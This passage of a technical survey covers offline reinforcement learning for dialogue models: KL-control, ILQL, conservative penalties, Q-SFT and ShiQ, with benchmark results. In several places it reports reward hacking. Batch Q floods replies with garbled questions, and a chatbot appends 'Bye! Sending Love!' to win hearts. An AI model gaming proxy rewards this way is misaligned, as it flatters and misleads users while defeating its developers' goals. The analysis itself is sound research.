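| Batch Q | 8.70 | 1.15 | 11.91 |

Batch Q is ordinary Q-learning on the fixed data, with a hard maximum and no penalty. In the first round, the KL-control bots beat Batch Q and DBCQ by a statistically significant margin, as Jaques and colleagues had set out to show. The two forms of KL-control swapped ranks between rounds, and neither was clearly better. But the untouched language model ranked first in both rounds. In the first, its 95% confidence interval was 14.1 to 18.0, compared with 10.6 to 13.8 for the best KL-control bot. The smaller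 2019 trial, with 14,232 pairs and 90 raters, also showed no gain in ratings over the prior.

### How Batch Q exploited the question reward

A reply earned half a point if it contained a question word and another half if it contained a question mark. Under this reward, Batch Q asked only questions and made every reply as long as the limit allowed. It answered a casual hello with strings such as "how do you work for you". Its diversity score of 1.15 is close to the lowest possible.

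Asking questions all the time is a correct solution to a badly chosen reward, and a perfect value function would also have favoured it. The ungrammatical phrases and the length are harder to explain that way. One question word and one question mark are enough for the full question reward, so further questions add nothing, and the repetition measures penalise them. Garbled phrases add no reward either. Both the garbling and the length look like value errors. A hard maximum selects for such errors, and repeated backups turn them into a preference for long texts.

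The question reward can be exploited even without a learned value function, as another experiment by members of the same group shows. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained bots by having them talk to copies of themselves. One method, REINFORCE, adjusts the probability of each word according to the reward that followed it, without a Q-network or bootstrapping. When rewarded only for questions, the REINFORCE bot learned to repeat a single question. Raters gave it a total of 9.80 on four seven-point scales, the lowest score of the ten single-reward bots, but had the longest chats with it.

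### Why every bot fell below the language model

Jaques and colleagues give three reasons for the ratings: repetition, a small dataset and an incomplete set of rewards. Diversity fell the most, accounting for more than a third of the drop from the language model to either KL-control bot, and in the transcripts the reinforcement learning bots did repeat themselves more. The researchers suspect that, with so little data, the bots narrowed their output to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in the recordings. They also doubt that their eight measures cover what makes a good conversation.

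There is strong evidence that the rewards were incomplete. People who talked to the KL-control bots expressed more positive sentiment and laughed more than people who talked to the language model, so the bots did elicit the human responses they were trained for. But they did this with cheerful, supportive and rather uniform messages, such as "i hope you have a great day", and the same people rated the conversations lower. Better value estimates would not have fixed this mismatch between the rewards and people's ratings.

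Avoiding repetition, however, made up 30% of the reward. The exact KL-control solution multiplies the probability of a whole reply by exp(R/c), apart from normalization, where R is the reply's reward. The reward weights add up to one, and c was 2. If each measure spans about one point and is counted once per reply, the best possible reply becomes about 1.65 times as likely, relative to the worst, as it was under the language model. The repetition measures count words and may span more than a point, but they push towards variety. Diversity instead fell from 4.05 to 2.30, a much larger change in the opposite direction. Some of the drop could be a trade-off against the other six measures, and scaling the rewards differently would change this estimate. Still, the drop suggests that the trained networks were some way from the exact solution, and that errors in the learned values account for part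 of the lost diversity.

The team also trained eight KL-control bots on one reward measure each. All eight scored higher than the Ψ bot trained on the full mixture, which scored 11.30, although the raters were probably different. The best of them, trained only to avoid repetition, scored 15.48, which is within the margin of error of the language model's 16.03. A bot trained directly on upvotes and downvotes scored 14.53 and earned no more upvotes than the others, which the authors attribute to how seldom people voted.

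Saleh and colleagues provide a rough upper limit on how much of the drop in quality offline value learning can explain. With a combination of five rewards, their REINFORCE bot scored 13.84 on the four scales and a bot trained offline with Ψ-learning scored 11.17, against 14.27 for the original language model. Optimizing these rewards lowered the score by about 0.4 points when the learner used observed returns, and by 3.1 when it learned values from a fixed dataset. Value errors don't explain the whole difference, since only the REINFORCE bot could generate new conversations. Their own method scored 14.49, slightly above the language model. It adjusts both the individual words and a hidden vector that shapes the whole utterance, which makes it easier to learn from rewards that depend on more than one word, such as a reward for avoiding repetition.

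Snell and colleagues later compared methods on an image-guessing dialogue task, holding the reward and the data fixed. Ψ-learning averaged a reward of −10.05, barely better than plain fine-tuning (−10.85) and far worse than their own offline method (−5.57). In that task at least, the way Ψ-learning learned the values limited its performance.

Offline learning can outperform ordinary training in dialogue. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) reports gains of about 5% on three task-oriented datasets, in which the system has to get something done for the user. The reward measured how close the system's reply was in meaning to the one a human had given. A policy that stays near the data will almost necessarily do well on such a reward, whereas rewarding laughter and cheerfulness can pull a policy away from good conversation.

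### Implicit feedback since 2020

Incomplete rewards still cause trouble in today's much better language models, including in systems that use no token-level values. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's message, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, sampled four answers at a time, trained on the best and kept a KL penalty. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When they gave the heart reward too much weight, the model began ending messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". This is the same type of exploit as Batch Q's questions, though the English is fluent.

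*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) concludes that models of user signals are unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the signal favours long answers over useful questions. They also give it at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. The production team now uses these models only as an additional score for ranking sampled answers.

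*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the 2020 study in design. It concerns a mental health chatbot, and its value model scores complete replies, not tokens, and predicts 39 kinds of user behaviour, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning within days. Like Jaques and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found that the outcome they cared about, users coming back, was too sparse to optimize directly, and that frequent small signals worked better. In simulated conversations, rewarding agreement alone produced 95% of the gain in predicted return that a mixture of 26 signals did, but users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Only the mixture raised positive feeling and appreciation without a measurable change in distress.

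They then trained these preferences into the chatbot's weights. Every training objective that included a reference policy beat best-of-N selection with the same value model on predicted return, while the objectives without one scored lower than best-of-N. A model trained with one of the reference-policy objectives still collapsed into repeating a filler token. But in a live trial, the version they released improved retention and increased the constructive behaviours that the value model was trained to predict.

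## Implicit language Q-learning

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) is an offline method that learns token values without taking a maximum over the vocabulary. KL-control limits the harm from tokens that the data does not cover, but its training target still sums over every token, including those whose values are guesses. ILQL uses only the tokens that appear in the data. Snell and colleagues (2023) adapted it from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) tested on simulated robots in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*.

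### Approximating a maximum with expectiles

An ordinary Q-learning target needs the value of the best next token. IQL replaces that maximum with a statistic of the tokens that the data contains, called an expectile. The τ-expectile of a random value q is the number m that minimizes the average of

|τ − 1(q < m)| (q − m)²,

where 1(q < m) is one if q is below m and zero otherwise. With τ = 0.5, errors on both sides count equally and m is the ordinary mean. With τ = 0.9, values above m count nine times as much as values below it, which pulls m upwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance

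τ E[max(q − m, 0)] = (1 − τ) E[max(m − q, 0)].

In the lecture example, "bad" follows "Not" 25% of the time and has a Q-value of 0.8. "Good" follows it 75% of the time and has a Q-value of 0. The balance then gives m = 0.8τ/(3 − 2τ). The last column of the table shows the same calculation for data in which "bad" follows only 1% of the time.

| τ | Expectile, "bad" in 25% of the data | Expectile, "bad" in 1% of the data |
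|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Suppose the network also assigns a value of 3 to "purple", which never follows "Not" in the data. An ordinary maximum would then be 3, but the expectile would not change, because the training loss has no term for "purple". Kostrikov and colleagues proved that the expectile never exceeds the value of the best action in the data and approaches that value as τ approaches one.

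An expectile also depends on how common the good token is, as the last column shows. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, gives 0.7 as the typical setting. At that setting, a good continuation that appears once in a hundred cases barely affects the value.

A higher τ brings the expectile closer to the maximum but also selects more strongly for error. With the normally distributed errors of the earlier worked example (standard deviation 0.1, true values of zero), the expectile is too high by 0.03 at τ = 0.7 and by 0.17 at τ = 0.99, compared with 0.05 for the soft backup and 0.4 for the hard maximum. On a set of standard offline tasks, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high expectile cut IQL's total return by 16.2%.

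A long text usually occurs only once in a dataset, with a single next token. The expectile of a single value is that value, so a network that memorized every text would learn nothing about better alternatives. The improvement has to come from generalization, where the network treats similar texts as one state and takes the expectile over all their continuations.

### The value network and its training

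Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on the dataset, which reinforcement learning researchers call behaviour cloning because the model copies whatever the data contains. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy π_ref. Small output networks on top of a transformer, called heads, estimate the values. At each position, a Q head outputs one value for every token in the vocabulary, and a V head outputs a single value for the text so far.

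For each recorded token a after text s, training lowers two losses. The first moves the Q head towards the reward plus the value of the next state:

( r(s,a) + γ V(s′) − Q(s,a) )².

The other moves V(s) towards an upper expectile of the Q-values, using the asymmetric square defined above with q = Q̂(s,a) and m = V(s). ILQL trains two Q heads, and Q̂ is the smaller of the values from their slowly updated copies. If the two heads' errors were independent, this minimum would be too low by 0.56 standard deviations on average, which would more than offset the upward shift from an expectile at τ = 0.7. But the heads sit on the same transformer and probably share many errors, which makes the underestimate smaller.

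A single network could in principle do both jobs if Q were fit directly to an upper expectile of its targets. Kostrikov and colleagues rejected this because the targets also vary by chance, so an action that happened to lead to a good state once would look like a good action. In dialogue, the chance comes from the other person's reply. If one user in twenty responds warmly to a dull question, an upper expectile over targets would overvalue the question. Fitting Q with ordinary squared error averages over the replies, and the expectile in V then selects only among the model's own tokens.

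### Why unseen tokens return during decoding

IQL for robots turns its values into a policy through advantage-weighted regression (AWR). This is supervised training on the recorded actions, in which each action has weight exp(λ(Q − V)), so the policy imitates good actions more strongly than bad ones. AWR never looks up the value of an unseen action. ILQL leaves the fine-tuned model's weights as they are and changes its probabilities at each step of decoding:

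π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp( λ (Q(s,a) − V(s)) ).

This amounts to adding λ(Q − V) to the model's logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities from which it computes the next token's probabilities. V(s) is the same for every token, so it cancels in the normalization and the Q-values alone determine the change. The formula has the same form as the optimal policy under the KL penalty.

Snell and colleagues found that this decoder could pick tokens that never appeared in the data. A model that matched the data exactly would give such tokens zero probability, which would stay zero when multiplied by any exponential. But a trained language model gives every token at least a small probability. The Q head has no training target for unseen tokens, so the decoder multiplies that small probability by the exponential of an arbitrary Q-value.

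Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and its Q-value is too high by 1, while all other tokens have Q = V. At λ = 4, its weight rises 55-fold, and the decoder picks it about 0.5% of the time. If one such token were available at every step, a 100-token answer would have a 42% chance of containing at least one. At λ = 16, the token's weight rises almost nine-million-fold, and the decoder picks it 99.9% of the time. Both values of λ fall within the range of 1 to 32 used in later experiments with ILQL.

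Results on Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, show how much the reference model matters. When Snell and colleagues ignored the reference model and always chose the token with the highest Q-value, the average score was −6.00, the worst possible, since each wrong guess loses one point. Expectile training kept unseen tokens out of the learning targets, but it did not produce a usable ranking of the whole vocabulary.

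### Filtering, temperature and the conservative penalty

Snell and colleagues describe three ways to fix this. The first, top-p filtering, keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest before the reweighting. With p = 0.99, this would normally remove the overrated token in the example. The second, a lower temperature, sharpens the reference model's distribution without removing any tokens. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. If one ordinary token has 90% of the probability, the overrated token's share at λ = 16 falls from 99.9% to about 10%, so temperature alone may not be enough under strong guidance. Both methods also suppress good tokens that are rare, because they consider only how likely a token is.

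The third fix changes the Q-values. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the training loss, which at each position is

α [ log Σ_a′ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a) ],

where a is the recorded token and α is the penalty weight. Moving Q(s,a) inside the logarithm turns the bracket into

−log( exp Q(s,a) / Σ_a′ exp Q(s,a′) ).

The conservative penalty is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary next-token training with Q-values in place of logits, so on a text dataset it trains the Q head partly as a language model. Minimizing it raises the Q-value of the recorded token and lowers every other token's Q-value in proportion to that token's softmax probability, exp Q(s,a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all tokens.

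The effect on each token follows from minimizing both losses together. Let p(a) be the frequency with which token a follows text s in the data, y(a) its training target and σ(a) its share of the softmax. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for any token with p(a) above zero,

Q(s,a) = y(a) + (α/2)( 1 − σ(a)/p(a) ).

The penalty leaves a token's value at its target when the token's softmax share matches its frequency in the data, and lowers the value when the token is rarer in the data than in the softmax. A token with p(a) = 0 has no squared error to counter the penalty, so its value keeps falling. Given enough training, even a small α can separate seen from unseen tokens while leaving the values of common tokens nearly intact. But a large α pulls the Q-values towards the log-frequencies of the data, which the decoder then counts twice because π_ref already contains them. Q-SFT, a later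 method, takes this further and uses a weighted cross-entropy loss to train a model's token probabilities to serve as Q-values.

### Several rounds of improvement or one

ILQL uses its expectile estimates in its own training targets, so it carries out several rounds of policy improvement, whereas the method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues carries out only one. Snell and colleagues illustrate the difference with their film review example. Their figure gives the average value of "The movie wasn't good" as −6.4, which must be a misprint, since no reward in the example is below −1. The example's data give about −0.64, which means that about 18% of the continuations are positive, since endings are worth −1 or +1.

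After the first round, the improved policy opens with "was" and earns a reward of 0.5. It would choose "It was fantastic!" after "wasn't good", but it never writes "wasn't good". The second round evaluates this improved policy. Since following "wasn't good" with "It was fantastic!" earns a reward of 1.0, the opening changes to "wasn't".

Expectiles reach this result only if τ is high enough. The expectile of the two endings is −0.32 at τ = 0.7, 0.33 at τ = 0.9 and 0.91 at τ = 0.99. It exceeds the safe opening's value of 0.5 only when τ is above 0.93, so with the typical setting ILQL would choose the same opening as a single-step method. How much repeated improvement helps depends on the data, especially on how often it contains good endings after bad starts.

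Among robot tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues found the largest benefit in mazes, where the learner has to join parts of different recorded paths into a route that no single recording contains, which reinforcement learning researchers call stitching. Single-step methods did well on simple walking tasks but very badly on the mazes.

### Visual Dialogue and Reddit

In Visual Dialogue, an agent asks questions to identify a picture it cannot see. Snell and colleagues tested several rewards on the same recorded dialogues. One reward penalized yes/no questions, which people often ask, so a model trained to imitate the dialogues did badly.

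| Method | Average reward, yes/no version |
|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 |
| Single-step improvement | −5.91 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −7.32 |
| Ψ-learning | −10.05 |
| Fine-tuning only | −10.85 |

ILQL scored highest, but one round of improvement achieved 94% of ILQL's gain over fine-tuning. Learning reliable values from the recorded tokens mattered far more here than repeating the improvement. Conservative Q-learning, which relies on the penalty and has no expectile, also beat fine-tuning by a wide margin but scored clearly lower than both methods that avoid taking a maximum.

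ILQL gained almost nothing when the recorded text was already close to optimal for the reward. This is expected, since a reweighted policy can improve on the data only by favoring better continuations over worse ones, and near-optimal data has few worse ones. The size of ILQL's advantage therefore depends as much on the mismatch between data and reward as on the learning method.

On Reddit comments, Snell and colleagues used rewards for avoiding toxic language and for attracting upvotes. When they scored the upvote-trained agents for toxicity, all received exactly −5.00. Separately trained agents writing varied comments would be unlikely to tie to two decimal places. More probably, each agent's comments all received the same score, perhaps because the agents had settled on a few stock replies.

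The paper does not print those comments, but its appendix supports this reading. It reports a sharp drop in ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text, and mentions short comments such as "Yes" and "Thank you". Short agreeable replies may attract upvotes, in which case the fault lies in the reward. The Q-function may also overrate them. The published scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, because they do not compare estimated values with the upvotes people would actually give.

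ILQL requires choosing at least three settings: the expectile, the guidance strength and the penalty weight. The best choices vary greatly between tasks. The later *LMRL Gym* experiments (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) used a guidance strength of 1 for one game and 32 for another, and penalty weights from 0.0001 to 1. They kept the expectile at 0.7 except for mazes, where they used 0.99. This tuning is awkward in offline learning because the only way to find out whether a setting works is to let the model interact with people or a simulator.

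### Treating a whole reply as the action

The problem of unseen tokens shrinks if the language model proposes complete replies and the value function only ranks them. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) took this approach with a chatbot that sells second-hand goods. The paper used 6,682 Craigslist advertisements, along with recorded negotiations between people who played buyer and seller. The bot earned a reward proportional to the sale price, with 10 points for a sale at the full list price, and lost 20 points if the negotiation ended in a rejection.

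For each turn, a fine-tuned language model wrote five candidate replies, and the program sampled five candidate prices. The Q-function scored all 25 combinations. The training target also took its maximum only over proposals from the language model. Verma and colleagues note that a Q-function trained only on recorded replies is unlikely to be accurate for arbitrary strings. One version also added the conservative penalty. The bot got better prices and closed more deals than earlier reinforcement learning methods. Always choosing the highest-scoring reply made the conversations repetitive, so the final system sampled replies with probability proportional to exp(Q).

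*CHAI* can only choose among the utterances that the frozen language model proposes. Zhou and colleagues compared it with *ArCHer*, which also assigns values to whole utterances but trains the model that writes them. Both methods collected new conversations during training. *CHAI* often improved faster at the start and then levelled off at a lower score, probably because choosing among five candidates leaves little room for improvement. It also took about four times as long to run as *ArCHer*. On the game Twenty Questions, which deducts a point for each wrong question, *ArCHer* passed an average score of −17 after fewer than 1,000 sampled conversations, while PPO needed more than 100,000.

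Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for assigning values to whole utterances instead of tokens. Their upper bound on the mean squared error of the advantages is γ√L times larger for a token-level value function than for an utterance-level one, where L is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance and γ is the discount factor per utterance. For L = 64 and γ = 0.95, that is a factor of 7.6. This is a worst-case bound, and errors in practice may differ less. Their analysis also shows that both versions need the same data coverage. Assigning values to whole utterances shortens the chain of bootstrapping, but the dataset still contains only a tiny fraction of the possible replies.

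That limit matters when the policy trains on a fixed dataset. Zhou and colleagues tried several offline versions of *ArCHer* on Twenty Questions, where a score of −20 means the agent never guessed the word.

| Value function | Policy training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, utterance level | AWR on recorded replies | −14.1 |
| Single-step, utterance level | AWR on recorded replies | −14.5 |
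| IQL, utterance level | REINFORCE with an imitation term | −15.3 |
| None | Fine-tuning on the best conversations | −15.4 |
| None | Fine-tuning on all conversations | −16.8 |
| IQL, utterance level | REINFORCE alone | −20 |

The three IQL versions differ in how freely the policy can move away from the data. REINFORCE samples new replies from the policy and reinforces those that the value function rates highly. With no new conversations to correct the ratings, it got the worst possible score, below that of plain imitation. Adding an imitation term recovered most of the lost score, and AWR, which only reweights recorded replies, did best. The same kind of value function therefore helped or harmed the policy depending on how strongly the policy could select for its errors. Repeated improvement again added little, raising the score from −14.5 to −14.1.

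### ILQL against Monte Carlo regression

*LMRL-Gym* is a benchmark for reinforcement learning on multi-turn language tasks. Abdulhai, Snell and colleagues built five text games and three dialogue tasks, each with a fixed dataset and a simulator for testing agents. They compared ILQL with Monte Carlo regression, both of which use learned values to reweight a fine-tuned model's token probabilities during decoding.

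In the scores below, 0 is the lowest possible result, 50 is the dataset average and 100 is the maximum. "Partial" versions hide the agent's location.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Monte Carlo | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.2 | 75.0 | 99.9 |
| Maze, partial | 53.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 |
| Text navigation | 53.7 | 71.9 | 91.8 |
| Text navigation, partial | 49.7 | 71.6 | 83.7 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
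| Chess | 47.2 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 50.2 | 45.8 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 57.2 | 46.3 |

ILQL's largest advantages are in the maze and navigation games, whose datasets require stitching, or combining parts of different recordings. Each maze recording stays within one of three sections, so none leads from a distant start to the goal. Monte Carlo regression gives a low value to every move in a section where no recorded path reached the goal. Bootstrapping can carry the goal's value across the boundary between sections. ILQL's advantage on these datasets matches what Kostrikov and colleagues found with robots.

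Monte Carlo regression, the simpler method, outperformed ILQL in all three dialogue tasks. In Car Dealer, where the agent negotiates a sale, ILQL barely improved on fine-tuning. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping is harder to scale to complex text. This would make sense if errors accumulate over many tokens, which Monte Carlo targets avoid. But complex language can't be the whole explanation, because Monte Carlo regression also did better in chess endgames, which consist of short moves in standard notation. It won 69.3% of those games, compared with 56.7% for ILQL.

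The two methods also differed in more than their training target. In the dialogue tasks, Abdulhai and colleagues used a guidance strength of 16 for Monte Carlo regression and 4 for ILQL, so ILQL departed less from the fine-tuned model for the same difference in Q-values. They may have used the lower setting because stronger guidance made ILQL worse, which would suggest that its values were less reliable, but the published scores are not enough to tell. All the agents were versions of GPT-2 (2019) with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models might generalize better between similar texts, and the expectile depends on this generalization.

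The benchmark checks language quality only once, for Monte Carlo regression. Sixteen people rated how natural conversations were, half of which came from a GPT model and half from the value-guided agent. They rated 58.5% of the agent's conversations neutral or better, against 55.6% of GPT's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guidance with learned token values therefore need not damage the language, at least on tasks that reward winning a game or closing a sale and not the wording itself.

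## Training a model's own logits to be Q-values

Implicit language Q-learning adds output heads to a language model to estimate values. But the model already computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and several recent methods train these logits to serve as Q-values.

One motive is to save memory and compute. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn et al., 2025) notes that some value-based methods keep up to five networks in memory, which is impractical when each has billions of parameters. A decoder that multiplies π_ref by exp(λQ) also has to run the reference model for every token. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) gives another motive. A new head starts from random weights, so it can use the model's internal representations but discards the next-token probabilities that pretraining produced.

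### Why a plain Q-learning update fails

Let ℓ(s,a) be the logit of token a after text s, and let v(s) = log Σ_a exp ℓ(s,a), which is called the log-partition. The model's probability for the token is then exp(ℓ(s,a) − v(s)). This equals the optimal policy under the KL penalty if the logits obey the Ψ-learning backup, which makes v(s) the soft value divided by β. Without a discount and multiplied through by β, the backup is

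β ℓ(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + β v(s′).

A plain Q-learning loss squares the difference between the two sides of the equation at every recorded token. Training normally starts from the reference model, whose logits are on the wrong scale for this equation. The pretraining loss depends only on probabilities, which don't change when the same number is added to every logit in a state, so pretraining doesn't make v(s) correspond to a reward.

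In the lecture example with β = 0.2, the soft value of the prompt is 0.76, so v should be 3.8 there. Suppose the reference model's log-partition is 12 for the prompt and 15 after "Very". The implied soft values are then 2.4 and 3.0, although no answer earns more than 1. If all rewards were zero, the reference policy would already be optimal, but the two sides would still differ by 0.2 × (15 − 12) = 0.6 at the first token. Clavier and colleagues point out that training would then change the network to remove a mismatch that does not affect the policy. Because all tokens share the same weights, these changes would probably also move the probabilities away from π_ref.

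The logits satisfy the equation for some reward, which Rafailov and colleagues use to interpret DPO, but that reward may not be the one developers chose. In *Supervised Optimism Correction*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary fine-tuning already gives a model an implicit Q-function. They conclude that this function overestimates the value of poor steps and so misleads beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

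One-step targets are also slow to carry a final reward back through a long text, because each update moves it back only one token. If each logit has its own table entry, a 300-token answer needs 300 updates before the reward affects its first token. Clavier and colleagues expect neural networks to behave similarly. When they trained a version of their method with one-step targets on chat data, it did not pass the reward back effectively.

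### Q-SFT: probabilities that represent values

Q-SFT avoids the scale problem by storing values in the model's probabilities instead of its logits. Hong and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that their discounted total never exceeds 1. For a recorded token a, training first computes the weight

w(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ max_a′ [ p(a′|s′) / π_ref(a′|s′) ],

where p comes from a slowly updated copy of the network, and π_ref is a second model that imitates the data. The loss is a cross-entropy like that of supervised fine-tuning, but the recorded token has a target probability of w instead of 1. The remaining 1 − w is spread evenly over all other tokens.

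The network that minimizes this loss gives each token a probability about equal to its frequency in the data times its value. After "Not" in the lecture example, "bad" appears 25% of the time and has a value of 0.8, so its probability becomes about 0.2. Dividing by 0.25 recovers the 0.8, which is why the target divides by π_ref. The probabilities can't equal the values themselves because probabilities must add up to one, and the values of several good tokens can add up to much more.

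The decoder samples tokens with probability proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(λ p(a|s)). This requires both the imitating model π_ref and the value model p, so Q-SFT avoids the extra heads but not the second network. Common tokens get an extra advantage because their frequency raises both π_ref and p. Since p cannot exceed 1, guidance can raise one token's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most exp(λ). Hong and colleagues used λ = 1 for their dialogue, shopping and household tasks, which caps the factor at about 2.7 per token. This strongly limits value exploitation, although the effect still compounds over a long text.

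Every token in a recorded state gets a training signal. Recorded tokens are trained towards frequency times value and unseen ones towards a probability close to zero, so the network has to extrapolate mainly in texts that the data does not contain. Hong and colleagues state a bound for tokens whose true value is not negligible:

Q*(s,a) ≥ p(a|s) ≥ π_ref(a|s) Q*(s,a).

The lower half follows because spreading the leftover weight only adds to a token's probability. The printed proof of the upper half has a gap because it requires the ratio p/π_ref at the next state to stay below the true value, which can fail for rare tokens. After "Not", about 0.8 of the probability is left over, which gives each of 20,000 tokens 0.00004. If π_ref gives one of them a probability of one in a million, its ratio is 40, and the maximum selects it. The target for "Not" would then be about 40 instead of 0.8. The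 maximum in the training target can therefore select low-value tokens, which Hong and colleagues regard as harmless because the policy will not choose them. Restricting that maximum to common tokens would prevent this, but the published method does not mention such a filter. The good results suggest that the trained networks did not reach such extremes.

Those results come mainly from GPT-2 medium, a model with 345 million parameters. Each score in the table is an average over 100 games.

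| Task | Fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |

For chess and Wordle, Hong and colleagues started from random weights, so these rows compare the learning rules without pretraining. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Q-SFT scored 0.63, against 0.57 for an offline version of *ArCHer* and 0.55 for fine-tuning. To test whether keeping the pretrained probabilities helps, they trained larger versions of GPT-2 on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data. Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL on the larger models, which supports their argument against adding new heads. They did not compare Q-SFT with Monte Carlo regression, which had beaten ILQL on Twenty Questions in Abdulhai and colleagues' benchmark.

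All these figures are task scores. Hong and colleagues did not compare the learned values with the returns that followed, so the experiments do not show whether Q-SFT overestimates less than other methods.

### ShiQ: values as changes in the logits

ShiQ, short for shifted Q, stores the value in the difference between the new logits and the reference model's logits. Clavier and colleagues subtract the reference model's log-partition from the value at each state, a form of reward shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The condition becomes

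β [ ℓ(s,a) − ℓ_ref(s,a) ] = r(s,a) + β [ v(s′) − v_ref(s′) ].

The left side is now the Q-value without the log-probability term. In the lecture example at β = 0.2, "bad" after "Not" has a Q-value of 0.8, so its logit rises by 4, while the logit of "good" does not change. This raises the probability of "bad" from 0.25 to 0.95, which matches the exact solution. All differences are zero at the start of training, so a reward of zero causes no update. Decoding does not require the reference model, because the trained model's policy is the ordinary softmax over its logits.

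To carry the reward back faster, Clavier and colleagues add up the condition from any token t to the end of the text. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

β [ v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t) ] = Σ_{k≥t} [ r_k − β log( π(a_k|s_k) / π_ref(a_k|s_k) ) ].

Under the optimal policy, the reward minus the penalty equals the prompt's soft value for every possible answer. Here that value is 0.76. "Very clear." has a reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.24, "Not bad." has a reward of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.04, and "Very dull." has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.76, negative because the new policy makes it much rarer. The ShiQ loss squares the difference between the two sides of this equation at every token, so the final reward reaches every token in the first update. The equation holds for answers from any policy, so recorded answers from another model need no correction.

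The loss directly trains only the logits of recorded tokens. At each position, the current log-partition cancels, and the recorded token's Q-value moves towards the final reward minus the penalties on the rest of that answer. Alternatives to the first token do not appear in the loss. Alternatives to later tokens enter only through the softmax denominator, which does not determine their separate values. Clavier and colleagues prove that the loss has the right minimum if the data covers every text that the reference model could write. A softmax gives every token some probability, so a finite dataset cannot meet this condition.

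An unseen token therefore starts with a Q-value of zero, which changes only as the network generalizes. Whether zero is a cautious starting value depends on the reward. If answers score between 0 and 1, unseen tokens initially look no better than the worst recorded answer. If answers score between −3 and −1, every unseen token initially looks better than the best recorded answer. With β = 0.1, a score of −1 for a one-token answer lowers that token's logit by 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to a token whose logit is unchanged. Adding a constant to all rewards would not change the exact optimum, but it could change what the trained model writes. The experiments do not vary this constant.

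Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored answers, ShiQ earned about the same reward as CoPG, even though CoPG trains on pairs of scored answers and ShiQ trained on single answers. DPO reached similar rewards but moved much further from the reference model. ShiQ also matched CoPG on Anthropic's datasets for helpful and harmless chat.

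ShiQ's advantage appeared on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns. There it outperformed multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG, which use only a conversation's total reward, while ShiQ also uses the position of each reward. The test set had only 40 of the benchmark's 200 examples. A variant that squares one difference per turn instead of one per token did just as well, and on the chat data a variant with one difference per answer also matched the full method. The gain therefore came from knowing which turn earned the reward, and token-level training added nothing measurable. The only setting where ShiQ alone consistently found the reward was a toy grid world that placed it partway along the route.

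The paper reports reward and KL divergence but does not measure overestimation. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that the KL penalty is ShiQ's only safeguard against favoring answers that a flawed reward model overrates.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a very similar method in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*. They also interpret logits as Q-values and square one difference per answer, but in their experiments the current model writes the training answers, so the method can correct overrated tokens as an online learner does. This also keeps the training texts close to those the trained policy would write, which matters because their bound on the lost reward grows with the mismatch between the two. With four answers per maths problem, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 28.9% for GRPO. These scores, too, measure whether the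 answers are correct, not whether the Q-values are accurate.

### GN-IVO: cancelling the partition function

The exact solution for whole answers reweights each answer y to a prompt x by exp(R/β) and then divides by

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( R(x,y)/β ).

This normalizer is the partition function. In the lecture example it is a sum over four answers and equals 44.6, but there are about 10⁴³⁰ texts of 100 tokens over a vocabulary of 20,000. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, show that the same number appears in the value of every partial answer. If y_<t is the beginning of an answer, then

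V(y_<t)/β = log Z(x) + log( π*(y_<t|x) / π_ref(y_<t|x) ).

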